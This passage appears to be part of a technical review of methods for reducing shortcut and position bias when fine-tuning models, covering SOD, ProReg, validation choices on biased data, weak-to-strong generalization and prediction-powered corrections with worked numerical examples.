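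The problem is worse when models write questions. One CoQAR passage is about the Canadian city of St. John's, and the dataset's question asks what year John Cabot arrived in the harbour. The answer is in the third sentence. The plainly fine-tuned model asks when the city was founded, using the sentence that contained the previous answer. SOD avoids this shortcut and asks "What is the second largest CMA in Atlantic Canada?", but that question comes from the first sentence, which is further from the correct one than the sentence the other model used. SOD's question still scores 22, above its average of 18.8 on such examples, because "what" and "in" appear in the same order in the dataset's question.

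Liu and colleagues offer examples like this as evidence that SOD can draw on any part of a document, but at least one of them is mislabelled. For a CNN/DM article about talks between the United States and Libya, they list the correct summary as coming from the third sentence and the standard fine-tuned model's summary as coming from the first. These labels are swapped, since the correct summary nearly repeats the first sentence and the model's summary nearly repeats the third. The fine-tuned model therefore did not rely on the opening in this case.

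The accuracy scores for SNLI and QNLI avoid the problem of word overlap, but they come from an easier test. The bias-conflicting pairs in these datasets lack the telltale words, so the shortcut leads to no answer instead of a wrong one. This may be why plain fine-tuning on SNLI scored only four points lower on bias-conflicting pairs than on bias-aligned ones. HANS is harder because its non-entailment pairs contain the misleading cue.

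All of these results come from training one small model, Flan-T5-large. The experiments with other Flan-T5 sizes changed only which model wrote the reference answers. Nobody seems to have published a replication of SOD or a later comparison that includes it. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) uses a related idea, training a model on reasoning that it produced when the relevant information was in a favourable position. The paper compares this version of its method with LongFaith and SeaLong, two recent methods for reasoning over long documents, but not with SOD.

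### ProReg's results on images

ProReg, which balances the label against the zero-shot prediction separately for each training example, produced larger gains in some tests. In *Debiased Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language Models by Prompt Regularization*, Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2023) applied it to CLIP for classifying images and to a similar model, ViLT, for answering questions about them.

The experiments used several kinds of shift between training and test data. In BAR, a set of photographs of actions, most training pictures of climbing show rock, while test pictures show snow. In NICO, animals and vehicles appear in different surroundings at test time. For example, a model might train on sheep in water and on roads, then be tested on sheep on grass. For DomainNet, the model trains on sketches, and the test adds clip art and paintings. In VQA-CP, most "what color" questions have the answer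 "white" in the training data and "black" in the test data.

| Test (accuracy, %) | Zero-shot | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a final layer built from class names | ProReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | 86.7 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 92.1 |
| NICO animals, familiar contexts | 93.3 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| NICO animals, unseen contexts | 92.5 | 85.3 | 91.7 | 94.4 |
| NICO vehicles, unseen contexts | 95.9 | 88.9 | 90.8 | 94.1 |
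| DomainNet, sketches | 58.2 | 75.9 | 75.8 | 75.6 |
| DomainNet, clip art and paintings | 63.7 | 55.8 | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| VQA-CP | 43.6 | 45.7 | 46.3 | 54.9 |

Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy by seven to eight points on NICO's unseen contexts and DomainNet's new styles. ProReg recovered slightly more than this loss on NICO's animals and on DomainNet, while keeping nearly all of fine-tuning's improvement on familiar data. On vehicles in unseen contexts, it scored 1.8 points below the zero-shot model, although Zhu and colleagues write that ProReg beats zero-shot prediction on every dataset.

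Part of ProReg's gain over plain fine-tuning comes from how the final layer is initialized. Plain fine-tuning here starts with a random final layer, while ProReg starts with one built from CLIP's representations of the class names. Changing only this initialization raised accuracy on animals in unseen contexts from 85.3% to 91.7%, and the zero-shot predictions added the remaining 2.7 points.

The quality of the reference may explain why these gains are larger than most of SOD's. On NICO and DomainNet, the zero-shot model did better than the plainly fine-tuned one specifically where the data had changed. In SOD's experiments, the untuned model did worse than the fine-tuned one on bias-conflicting examples in nine of the ten comparisons, so fewer of its answers were correct.

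A reference model can help even if it is less accurate overall than the fine-tuned model, as long as it does better on some types of question. On VQA-CP, the zero-shot model scored 77.7% on yes-or-no questions, and plain fine-tuning scored 44.2%. On questions with answers other than yes, no or a number, the zero-shot model scored 33.9% and plain fine-tuning scored 55.1%. ProReg scored 73.1% and 55.6% on the two types, close to the better model on both.

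ProReg also multiplies its KL term by a constant, which Zhu and colleagues set to 2 in every experiment. This strengthens the pull towards the zero-shot prediction. If the zero-shot model gives the true class a probability of 30%, training would settle on a probability of about 47% for that class, compared with 55% without the constant. On DomainNet, raising the constant improved accuracy on new styles but lowered it on sketches. A developer who had only sketches would therefore see a reason to lower the constant.

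### Choosing settings on biased data

Someone using SOD has to choose the mixing weight α, the pruning thresholds and when to stop training. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point by the score on the bias-aligned validation set, and the thresholds by the share of reference answers left after pruning. Neither rule needs bias-conflicting examples, so their results are a fair test of both. They don't explain how they chose α, but SOD beat plain fine-tuning at most values, so the exact value probably isn't critical.

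Other debiasing methods are often more sensitive. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a biased validation set leads to bad choices. The first is that settings that leave the bias in place tend to get the highest validation score.

The second concerns when to stop training. A network usually learns the shortcut first and the exceptions later. For part of training on Waterbirds, accuracy on bias-conflicting examples kept rising while accuracy on bias-aligned ones temporarily fell. Because most examples were bias-aligned, average accuracy fell too. A developer who stopped at the first decline in average accuracy would have stopped while the model was becoming less biased.

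The "price of unawareness" measures how much worst-group accuracy is lost by choosing settings without knowing the groups. It is the highest worst-group accuracy among the tested settings, divided by the worst-group accuracy of the setting with the highest average validation accuracy. A ratio of 1 means no loss. For *Just Train Twice* on Waterbirds, the ratio was 1.36. The chosen setting had a worst-group accuracy of 44.5%, about the same as the 44.9% from plain training, although another setting would have reached about 60%. For *Learning from Failure*, the ratio was 1.32 on Waterbirds and 5.26 on a task with coloured digits.

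Published comparisons often leave out this drawback. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chooses every method's final model by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels to compute, even for methods designed to work without them. The comparison is even, but it measures how those methods perform with information their intended users lack.

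A balanced validation set can have a similar effect. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports good worst-group results on Waterbirds when every choice is based on average validation accuracy, but notes that Waterbirds' validation set covers the groups fairly evenly. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoided this advantage by weighting the validation examples to match the skew of the training set.

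Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested methods for image models on small, strongly biased training and validation sets. The rare groups had too few examples for choosing models or settings reliably. Knowing each example's group therefore isn't enough if the validation set contains only a handful of bias-conflicting examples.

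### Choosing without bias annotations

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a method with no debiasing settings to tune. It records each training example's loss throughout an ordinary training run, then divides each class into two clusters of examples with similar loss histories. It repeats examples from the smaller cluster until the two are equal in size, and trains a new model on the balanced data. On Waterbirds, this raised the share of bias-conflicting examples in the training data from 5.0% to 66.5% and worst-group accuracy from 44.9% to 55.9%. On a part of CelebA where 0.8% of the examples were bias-conflicting, worst-group accuracy rose less, from 34.8% to 40.0%.

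The method from *Let Samples Speak* always uses the model from the end of training, so it doesn't require choosing a stopping point. Li and colleagues report an average worst-group accuracy of 82.0% over four datasets, the same as group DRO, which uses group labels. But their method learns its correction from the validation set, which is balanced for Waterbirds. Their comparison also lists *Just Train Twice* as needing no bias labels for validation, although its 86.7% on Waterbirds depended on them.

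Another possibility is to accept a small loss on biased data. *Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information* (2024) uses a rule from earlier work by Orgad and Belinkov, which selects the strongest debiasing setting that keeps at least 97% of the original model's accuracy. Plain fine-tuning scored 67.5 on bias-aligned CANARD questions, so the rule would require SOD to score at least 65.5. With α at 0.1, SOD scored 65.7 and would just pass, whereas choosing the highest score would rule it out. The rule assumes that a stronger setting removes more bias, but SOD's scores on bias-conflicting examples tended to fall as α rose.

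A more direct approach is to estimate the missing groups. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) first train a network on images without labels, then add a simple classifier that tends to rely on the easy feature. They group the validation examples by correct label and by this classifier's prediction, then average the accuracy over the groups. Examples that the biased classifier gets wrong then count as much as those it gets right, even if there are few of them.

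Suppose the biased classifier is right on 90% of the validation examples. Model A is correct on 98% of those and 20% of the rest, while model B is correct on 92% and 70%, respectively. Model A has slightly higher ordinary accuracy, at 90.2% to model B's 89.8%. If the two groups are weighted equally, model B scores 81% and model A scores 59%.

On corrupted photographs, this validation score correlated at 0.82 with accuracy on balanced test data. The correlation fell to 0.69 when the biased classifier came from ordinary supervised training. Such a classifier can fit the whole training set, including the exceptions, and then its mistakes no longer mark the rare groups. Tsirigotis and colleagues used this kind of score to make every choice, and their debiasing method reached worst-group accuracies of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for plain training. For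 Waterbirds, they started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet instead of pre-training their own without labels.

This score wouldn't work for SOD's datasets, because every validation example is bias-aligned. Tsirigotis and colleagues built a benchmark with the same problem, using photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects. The task is to name the object's shape, but each shape appears in only some of the colours in the training and validation data. The test set contains every combination.

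When the training data included half of the combinations, plain training scored 47.7% and group DRO 46.0%. Knowing the colours didn't help group DRO, because the data contained no exceptions to give more weight to. Tsirigotis and colleagues' method scored 80.5%. They attribute this to pre-training without labels rather than to their estimate of the bias. The result supports the idea that a pre-trained model can supply what a completely skewed dataset lacks, though here the model was the starting point for training, not a source of reference answers.

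### Finding shortcuts and building test groups

A developer could also search for the shortcut and then build the missing test. UNMASK, which expresses suspected shortcuts as executable code, does most of this automatically. Ravuru and Srivastava gave a language model 5,000 MNLI examples without their labels, and it proposed 625 patterns, such as "more than half of the words overlap". The system removed faulty and duplicate patterns, leaving 172. It then measured how strongly each was associated with a label in one part of the data, checked the association in another part, and kept ten.

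A pattern can be associated with a label in the data without the model using it. UNMASK therefore first checks whether the model still tends to give that label on examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. GPT-4o then edits examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label, and a second language model checks the edits. If the model's probability for the associated label falls clearly, UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut. Removing one form of word overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by 15 points on average.

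BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pattern with the strongest association, in which the first sentence contains a word like "always" and the second a word like "never". A developer who looked only at the data would have given this pattern the most attention. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. When several patterns occur together, UNMASK removes them all at once, so it may overstate the effect of any one of them.

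Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to train less biased models. They got the largest gain on HANS, from 52.4% to 65.0% for BERT, by reweighting the examples and pairing the classifier during training with a simple predictor that uses only the discovered patterns. Retraining just the last layer didn't help on this task but worked best on toxic comments, where it raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. The discovered patterns covered six of the eight demographic identities in that dataset but missed "male" and "female".

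A developer could also use these patterns to divide a validation set into groups, then choose α or a stopping point by the score on the weakest group. Ravuru and Srivastava don't test this use. SOD's training sets might contain no examples in which the pattern and the label disagree, so the developer would have to create them by editing. For CANARD, this could mean moving the sentence that contains the answer away from the previous answer and checking that the passage still makes sense. The developer would first have to discover that position was the problem, but UNMASK searches for patterns associated with class labels, which free-text answers don't have.

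## What the trained model inherits from a flawed reference

Some of the reference model's wrong answers survive pruning and become training targets. Khan and Misri's experiment suggests that errors do more harm when they follow a pattern.

Suppose the reference answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time. If its errors are random, the majority label among five similar questions with the same correct answer is right 84% of the time, and among 25 such questions it is right 98% of the time. A model that learns one answer for the whole group can therefore become more accurate than its labels.

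Now suppose the reference is always right about short passages and always wrong about long ones, which make up 30% of the data. It is still right 70% of the time, but every label on a long passage is wrong, so long passages have no correct majority to learn from. More data only makes the error more consistent. A model that can tell long passages from short ones will learn the error and stay at 70% accuracy.

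### Learning from a weaker model

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from weaker ones to study the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong student often did better than its weak teacher, an effect they call weak-to-strong generalization.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" trains a stronger student model on a weaker teacher's labels, then compares it with the same model trained on correct labels. In one experiment, the teacher was AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet. A student built on a newer model, DINO, reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones. The student trained on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet and the student trained on correct labels, or 42% of the gap. On language tasks,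 GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2.

The student did much worse when it could easily copy the teacher's mistakes. In one test, the student was a simple classifier using all of a language model's internal features, and the teacher used only some of them. The student could reproduce every error and hardly improved on the teacher. It did far better when Burns and colleagues instead gave it correct labels with enough flipped at random to match the teacher's accuracy. When they added random errors to the teacher's labels, the student ended up close to the teacher's original accuracy, so it had removed the random errors but kept the teacher's own.

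In another test, each question included the weak label, which made the label trivial to copy. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student corrects its teacher when the student can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors.

This is a problem for SOD because its teacher and student start as the same model. The student starts with all of the reference model's mistakes, so any improvement over the reference must come from the task labels or from pruning. SOD does have correct labels, which a weak-to-strong student lacks, but all of them are consistent with the shortcut.

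Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show how a teacher's systematic error limits the student. In their mathematical model, d is the distance between the student's weights and the correct ones. Near the correct weights, the pull towards them is at least

μd² − φd,

where μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull, and φ limits how far the teacher's bias can distort that pull. The expression is positive only when d is greater than φ/μ. The student can therefore improve at first and then stop at a level that depends on the teacher's bias.

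### When the teacher learned from skewed data

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study a teacher model trained on unbalanced groups. In their theory, an input has two kinds of features. Core features determine the correct answer, apart from random noise. Group features, such as whether a bird is in front of its usual background, show only whether the example belongs to the majority or the minority.

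The teacher trains on a small labelled set in which a share η_ℓ of the examples comes from the minority. It then labels a larger set of inputs, whose minority share is η_u, and the student trains on those labels. The test data have a minority share of η_t. Both models can represent the correct rule, but the teacher's representation mixes core and group features in more ways.

The first theorem gives the teacher's error, leaving out the noise that no model could predict:

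c × (p_T + ‖(η_t − η_ℓ)μ_T‖² / σ²).

The second gives the student's error:

c × (p_TS + ‖(η_u − η_ℓ)μ_T + (η_t − η_u)Ξμ_S‖² / σ²),

plus a term that becomes negligible when there are enough unlabelled inputs. The factor c grows with the noise in the labels and shrinks as the teacher gets more labelled examples. μ_T and μ_S describe how far apart the two groups are in the teacher's and student's representations, and σ² is the spread within a group. Ξ measures how much the two models' group features overlap. p_T reflects how many group features the teacher uses, and p_TS how many of these the student picks up.

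With no overlap, Ξ is zero and p_TS is 1. The student's error is then c × (1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)² × m), where m is ‖μ_T‖²/σ². The table shows example errors, in multiples of c, for p_T = 5, m = 100 and a balanced test set.

| Minority share in the teacher's labelled data | Minority share in the student's unlabelled data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 21 | 1 |
| 10% | 50% | 21 | 17 |
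| 40% | 40% | 6 | 1 |
| 40% | 10% | 6 | 10 |

The student does best when the group shares in its training data match those in the teacher's, even if both are far from balanced. A student that can't represent the teacher's group features learns the teacher's rule at the average of its own inputs. If that average matches the average of the teacher's training data, the student learns the rule where it is most accurate, much as a fitted line is most reliable near the average of the data used to fit it.

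If both models have the same representation, as in SOD, the student's error instead equals the teacher's. The overlap is then complete, so μ_S equals μ_T and p_TS equals p_T. The two terms in the student's formula add up to (η_t − η_ℓ)μ_T, which doesn't depend on η_u, so changing the mix of unlabelled inputs wouldn't help. This assumes enough varied inputs to determine all the student's weights, which SOD's 500 examples may not provide.

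The theory also leaves out bias that persists however much data the model has, which is the kind that matters most for SOD. Liu, Dong and Lei prove that with unlimited labelled data, their teacher learns the correct rule exactly, however skewed the groups are. Its errors come from noise in a limited number of labels. A reference model that favours the openings of documents could keep doing so however many documents it is trained on.

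### Testing the theory on images

Liu, Dong and Lei tested the theory with pairs of models drawn from five pre-trained image models, training only the final layer of each. They used four datasets, including Waterbirds and one of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, the student improved as its unlabelled data became more balanced. But when the teacher had learned from skewed data, balancing the unlabelled data made the student worse, as shown by its smaller advantage over the same teacher.

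These results suggest that balancing the inputs makes a biased teacher's labels less safe, because a balanced set includes more examples from the group the teacher has learned least about.

One remedy is to train the student again on the examples where it is most confident, using a loss that penalises disagreement with the teacher less severely than cross-entropy does, so that a wrong label the student finds very unlikely has less influence. The loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the student's probability for the teacher's label and q is between 0 and 1. If p is 0.01, cross-entropy is 4.61, but this loss is 1.37 when q is 0.7.

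The remedy improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. On Waterbirds, average accuracy rose by 7% and worst-group accuracy by 21%, relative to the student's earlier scores. When the teacher's data were skewed and the student's were balanced, selecting confident examples removed many minority examples from the student's data, making it more like the teacher's.

This remedy could increase bias in SOD. Discarding bias-conflicting inputs helps only because the teacher labels them badly, and SOD's training sets contain no bias-conflicting inputs. Nam and colleagues found that the same loss amplifies bias when a model trains on correct labels from a skewed dataset, and most of SOD's training loss comes from such labels.

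### Using weak labels selectively

Another option is to decide for each question whether the weak teacher or the strong student is more likely to be right. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train a classifier to predict whether the student knows the answer. If the predicted probability is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the teacher's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

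They tested this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. The percentages below are accuracies on questions about science (SciQ), short passages (BoolQ) and everyday situations (CosmosQA).

| Teacher and dataset | Teacher | Student, weak labels only | Student, selective labels | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
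| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| Qwen 1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen 1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| Qwen 1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

Selective labels helped in every case, although on BoolQ they still did much worse than correct labels. The classifier also needs correct answers to train on, but these can come from a different dataset. For SciQ, training it on questions about everyday situations worked about as well as training it on other science questions.

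SOD could use a similar classifier to select which reference answers to keep, but training it on CANARD's skewed labels would cause the same problem as SOD's overlap test. The reference's answer would count as correct only when the reference chose a favoured sentence. Training the classifier on a dataset without this shortcut could avoid the problem, if its judgments carried over to CANARD.

### Rewriting labels leaves some bias

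Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, study label refinement. A strong model is prompted with examples of a weak model's answers, then writes new answers for training. The strong model might learn what the examples have in common without repeating their mistakes.

Their theory treats a language model as a mixture of several ways of answering, such as different personas. Adapting the model changes how often it uses each one. When the strong model reads the weak examples, it has to infer which one they call for, and it may be wrong. If k is a way of answering, the share of refined answers that use it is

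the sum over k′ of (the correct share of k′) × (the probability of inferring k when k′ is right).

Suppose every answer should use a formal persona, but the model infers it from the examples only 90% of the time. Then 10% of the refined answers use the wrong persona, and refining more questions doesn't change that share.

Somerstep and colleagues prove that mixing weak labels with the original model's outputs also generally leaves a bias, because both sources are biased. SOD's mixture of task labels and reference answers has the same limit. The reference has so little weight that it can reduce the dataset's bias but can't cancel it.

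They propose a different use for weak labels, which is to divide the strong model's own answers into clusters, find the cluster most similar to the weak labels, and train only on that cluster. In a small experiment with GPT-4o-mini, training directly on weak labels taught the desired persona but reduced accuracy. Refinement preserved accuracy but didn't fully teach the persona, while the clustering method taught the persona and preserved accuracy. They describe the general procedure as idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. The procedure would also have trouble with SOD's data, where the skewed labels are compatible with both reading the passage and following the shortcut.

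### Accuracy and usefulness can differ

A less accurate teacher can be the better choice. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves this for students that learn a linear function of fixed features. Such a student inherits only the part of the teacher's error that it can represent. Suppose teacher A has a squared error of 10, of which the student can represent 1, and teacher B has a squared error of 4, all of which the student can represent. A student trained on A's labels does better than one trained on B's, even though B is more accurate.

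In simulations, the correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its usefulness was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions, and 0.34 when they had more structure. Li and Cai did not test real language models, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

They also show that unlabelled data isn't always enough to tell which teacher is better. In their example, u, z and v are independent inputs that are each +1 or −1, and the student can use only u and z. A teacher predicts 2u + z + v. The correct answer is ½u + v in one case and −½u − v in the other.

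In the first world, the teacher's squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so training on the teacher's labels does worse than using the teacher directly. In the second, the teacher's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25. The inputs and the teacher's predictions are the same in both worlds, so a developer who sees only these can't tell whether the student will improve on the teacher.

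A small number of correctly labelled examples can be enough to choose how to combine m teachers, because the choice requires estimating at most m − 1 quantities, however large the student is. The expected loss from choosing imperfectly is roughly proportional to (m − 1)/n, where n is the number of correctly labelled examples. These examples have to come from the data on which the student will be judged.

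### Correcting a reference with trusted labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a few trusted labels to correct a large number of predictions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for statistical estimates. The simplest version estimates an average, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes it as

λ × (average prediction on unlabelled data) + average of (correct value − λ × prediction) on labelled data.

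Suppose λ is 1 and a model places 60% of answers to 10,000 unlabelled questions in the opening of a document. On 200 labelled questions, it places 58% there, but the correct share is 43%. The model overestimates the share by 15 points, and subtracting those from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 45%. The method works even with a biased model, because the labelled examples measure its bias.

But the labelled and unlabelled data must come from the same distribution, as *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) points out. Suppose a reference model places 59% of its answers to ordinary CANARD questions in the two favoured places, which is the correct share. On the 500 skewed training questions, it places 75% there, while all of the labelled answers are there. The 25-point difference comes from the reference's ordinary mistakes, but the correction adds it to the accurate estimate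 of 59%, which raises the estimate to 84% and wrongly favours the shortcut.

The same problem arises when the correction is part of a training loss. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, write the loss as

L_n + λ × (L_N^f − L_n^f).

L_n is the loss on the trusted labels. L_n^f is the loss on the reference model's answers to the same inputs, and L_N^f is the loss on its answers to additional, unlabelled inputs. When both sets of inputs come from the same distribution, the terms in brackets cancel on average, so the training signal is right on average however biased the reference is. The additional answers can also make the signal less noisy.

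SOD has no additional inputs, so the two terms in brackets would be identical and cancel, leaving only L_n, which is plain fine-tuning. Collecting more inputs with the same skew would have the same result on average. The correction is designed to remove any lasting difference between the reference answers and the labels, but SOD relies on that difference to counteract the shortcut.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, show what the correction does to each training target. An unlabelled example keeps the reference's prediction, while a labelled example gets

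prediction + (total examples / labelled examples) × (label − prediction).

Suppose a quarter of the examples have labels, the reference gives the adjacent sentence a probability of 40%, and every label marks that sentence as correct. The target for a labelled example is 0.4 + 4 × 0.6 = 2.8. The other three quarters have a target of 0.4, so the average is exactly 1. If the model can't distinguish labelled questions from unlabelled ones, training will push it to follow the shortcut completely, giving the adjacent sentence a probability of 100%, even though most of the targets came from the reference.

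The method works well when the labels are representative. Pham and colleagues trained image generators on 1,250 human preferences and 3,750 preferences from another model. The correction raised an automatic quality score by 0.20 to 0.22 on a dataset where that model's preferences matched people's 83% of the time. The gain was only 0.02 to 0.03 on a dataset where they matched 93% of the time, because there was less bias to correct.

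The correction helped less when the image generator labelled its own training data, raising the score by 0.05. A model makes fewer mistakes on trusted labels it has already learned from than on new data, so its mistakes on those labels understate its bias. The same problem could affect FlanT5-large, whose instruction tuning included sources of most of SOD's datasets.

### Allowing some bias

Frankel and colleagues' own method, ABC-Align, corrects only part of the reference's bias. It multiplies the training signal from the trusted labels by a weight a, which leaves 1 − a times the original bias. Accepting some bias can be worthwhile when trusted labels are so scarce that relying on them makes training very noisy. In experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters, ABC-Align worked better than earlier methods that remove all the bias.

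If all the inputs have labels, the ABC-Align signal becomes a times the label signal plus (1 − a) times the reference signal. This is SOD's loss with a mixing weight α of 1 − a, but the two methods rest on opposite assumptions about which source is biased.

ABC-Align chooses a automatically. With plenty of unlabelled data, the best value is

a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the reference's bias, S is the label noise that the reference answers can't help to remove, and n is the number of trusted labels. If S/n is 1, a is 0.5 when B is 1 and 0.9 when B is 3. On SOD's data, the method would estimate B by comparing the reference with labels that all fit the shortcut. The more the reference disagreed with the shortcut, the less weight its answers would get.

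*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the correction to cases where the labelled data don't represent the target because labelled and unlabelled inputs have different distributions. Suppose bias-conflicting examples make up 1% of the labelled set but 41% of the target data. Giving each of them 41 times its usual weight would restore their share, but the estimate could be very noisy.

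*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that such methods require every relevant type of input to have some chance of getting a label. SOD's training sets contain no bias-conflicting examples, so reweighting can't restore them. The questions were also selected by the position of the correct answer, which the question and passage alone don't reveal with certainty. This makes the right weights even harder to work out from the inputs.

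### The least outside information needed

When the reference and the skewed labels disagree, there are at least two explanations. The reference may be wrong, or it may be following a rule that works on ordinary questions but fails here. Neither more reference answers nor more labels with the same skew can show which explanation is correct.

A small random sample of correctly labelled questions from the setting where the model will be used could separate the two biases. If 59 of 100 such questions have their correct answers in the places that CANARD's training labels always favour, the training set is skewed. If the reference chooses the opening sentence for 40 questions, but the opening sentence is correct for only 20, the reference has a bias of its own. Differences this large would be clear with 100 questions, but detecting a gain of one or two points, like most of SOD's, could take thousands.

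A developer could compare the reference's accuracy with the fine-tuned model's on this sample without labeling the shortcut or knowing what it is. But the sample has to include cases where the shortcut fails. If these make up 41% of ordinary questions, almost any random sample of 100 will contain many. If they make up only 1%, a sample that size will contain none of them 37% of the time.

A developer who knows one thing that shouldn't affect the answer could use it in place of the new labels. For example, if position is irrelevant, the developer can move the sentence that contains the answer and compare how often the reference and the fine-tuned model change their answers. However, someone has to suspect that position matters to the models before running this test.
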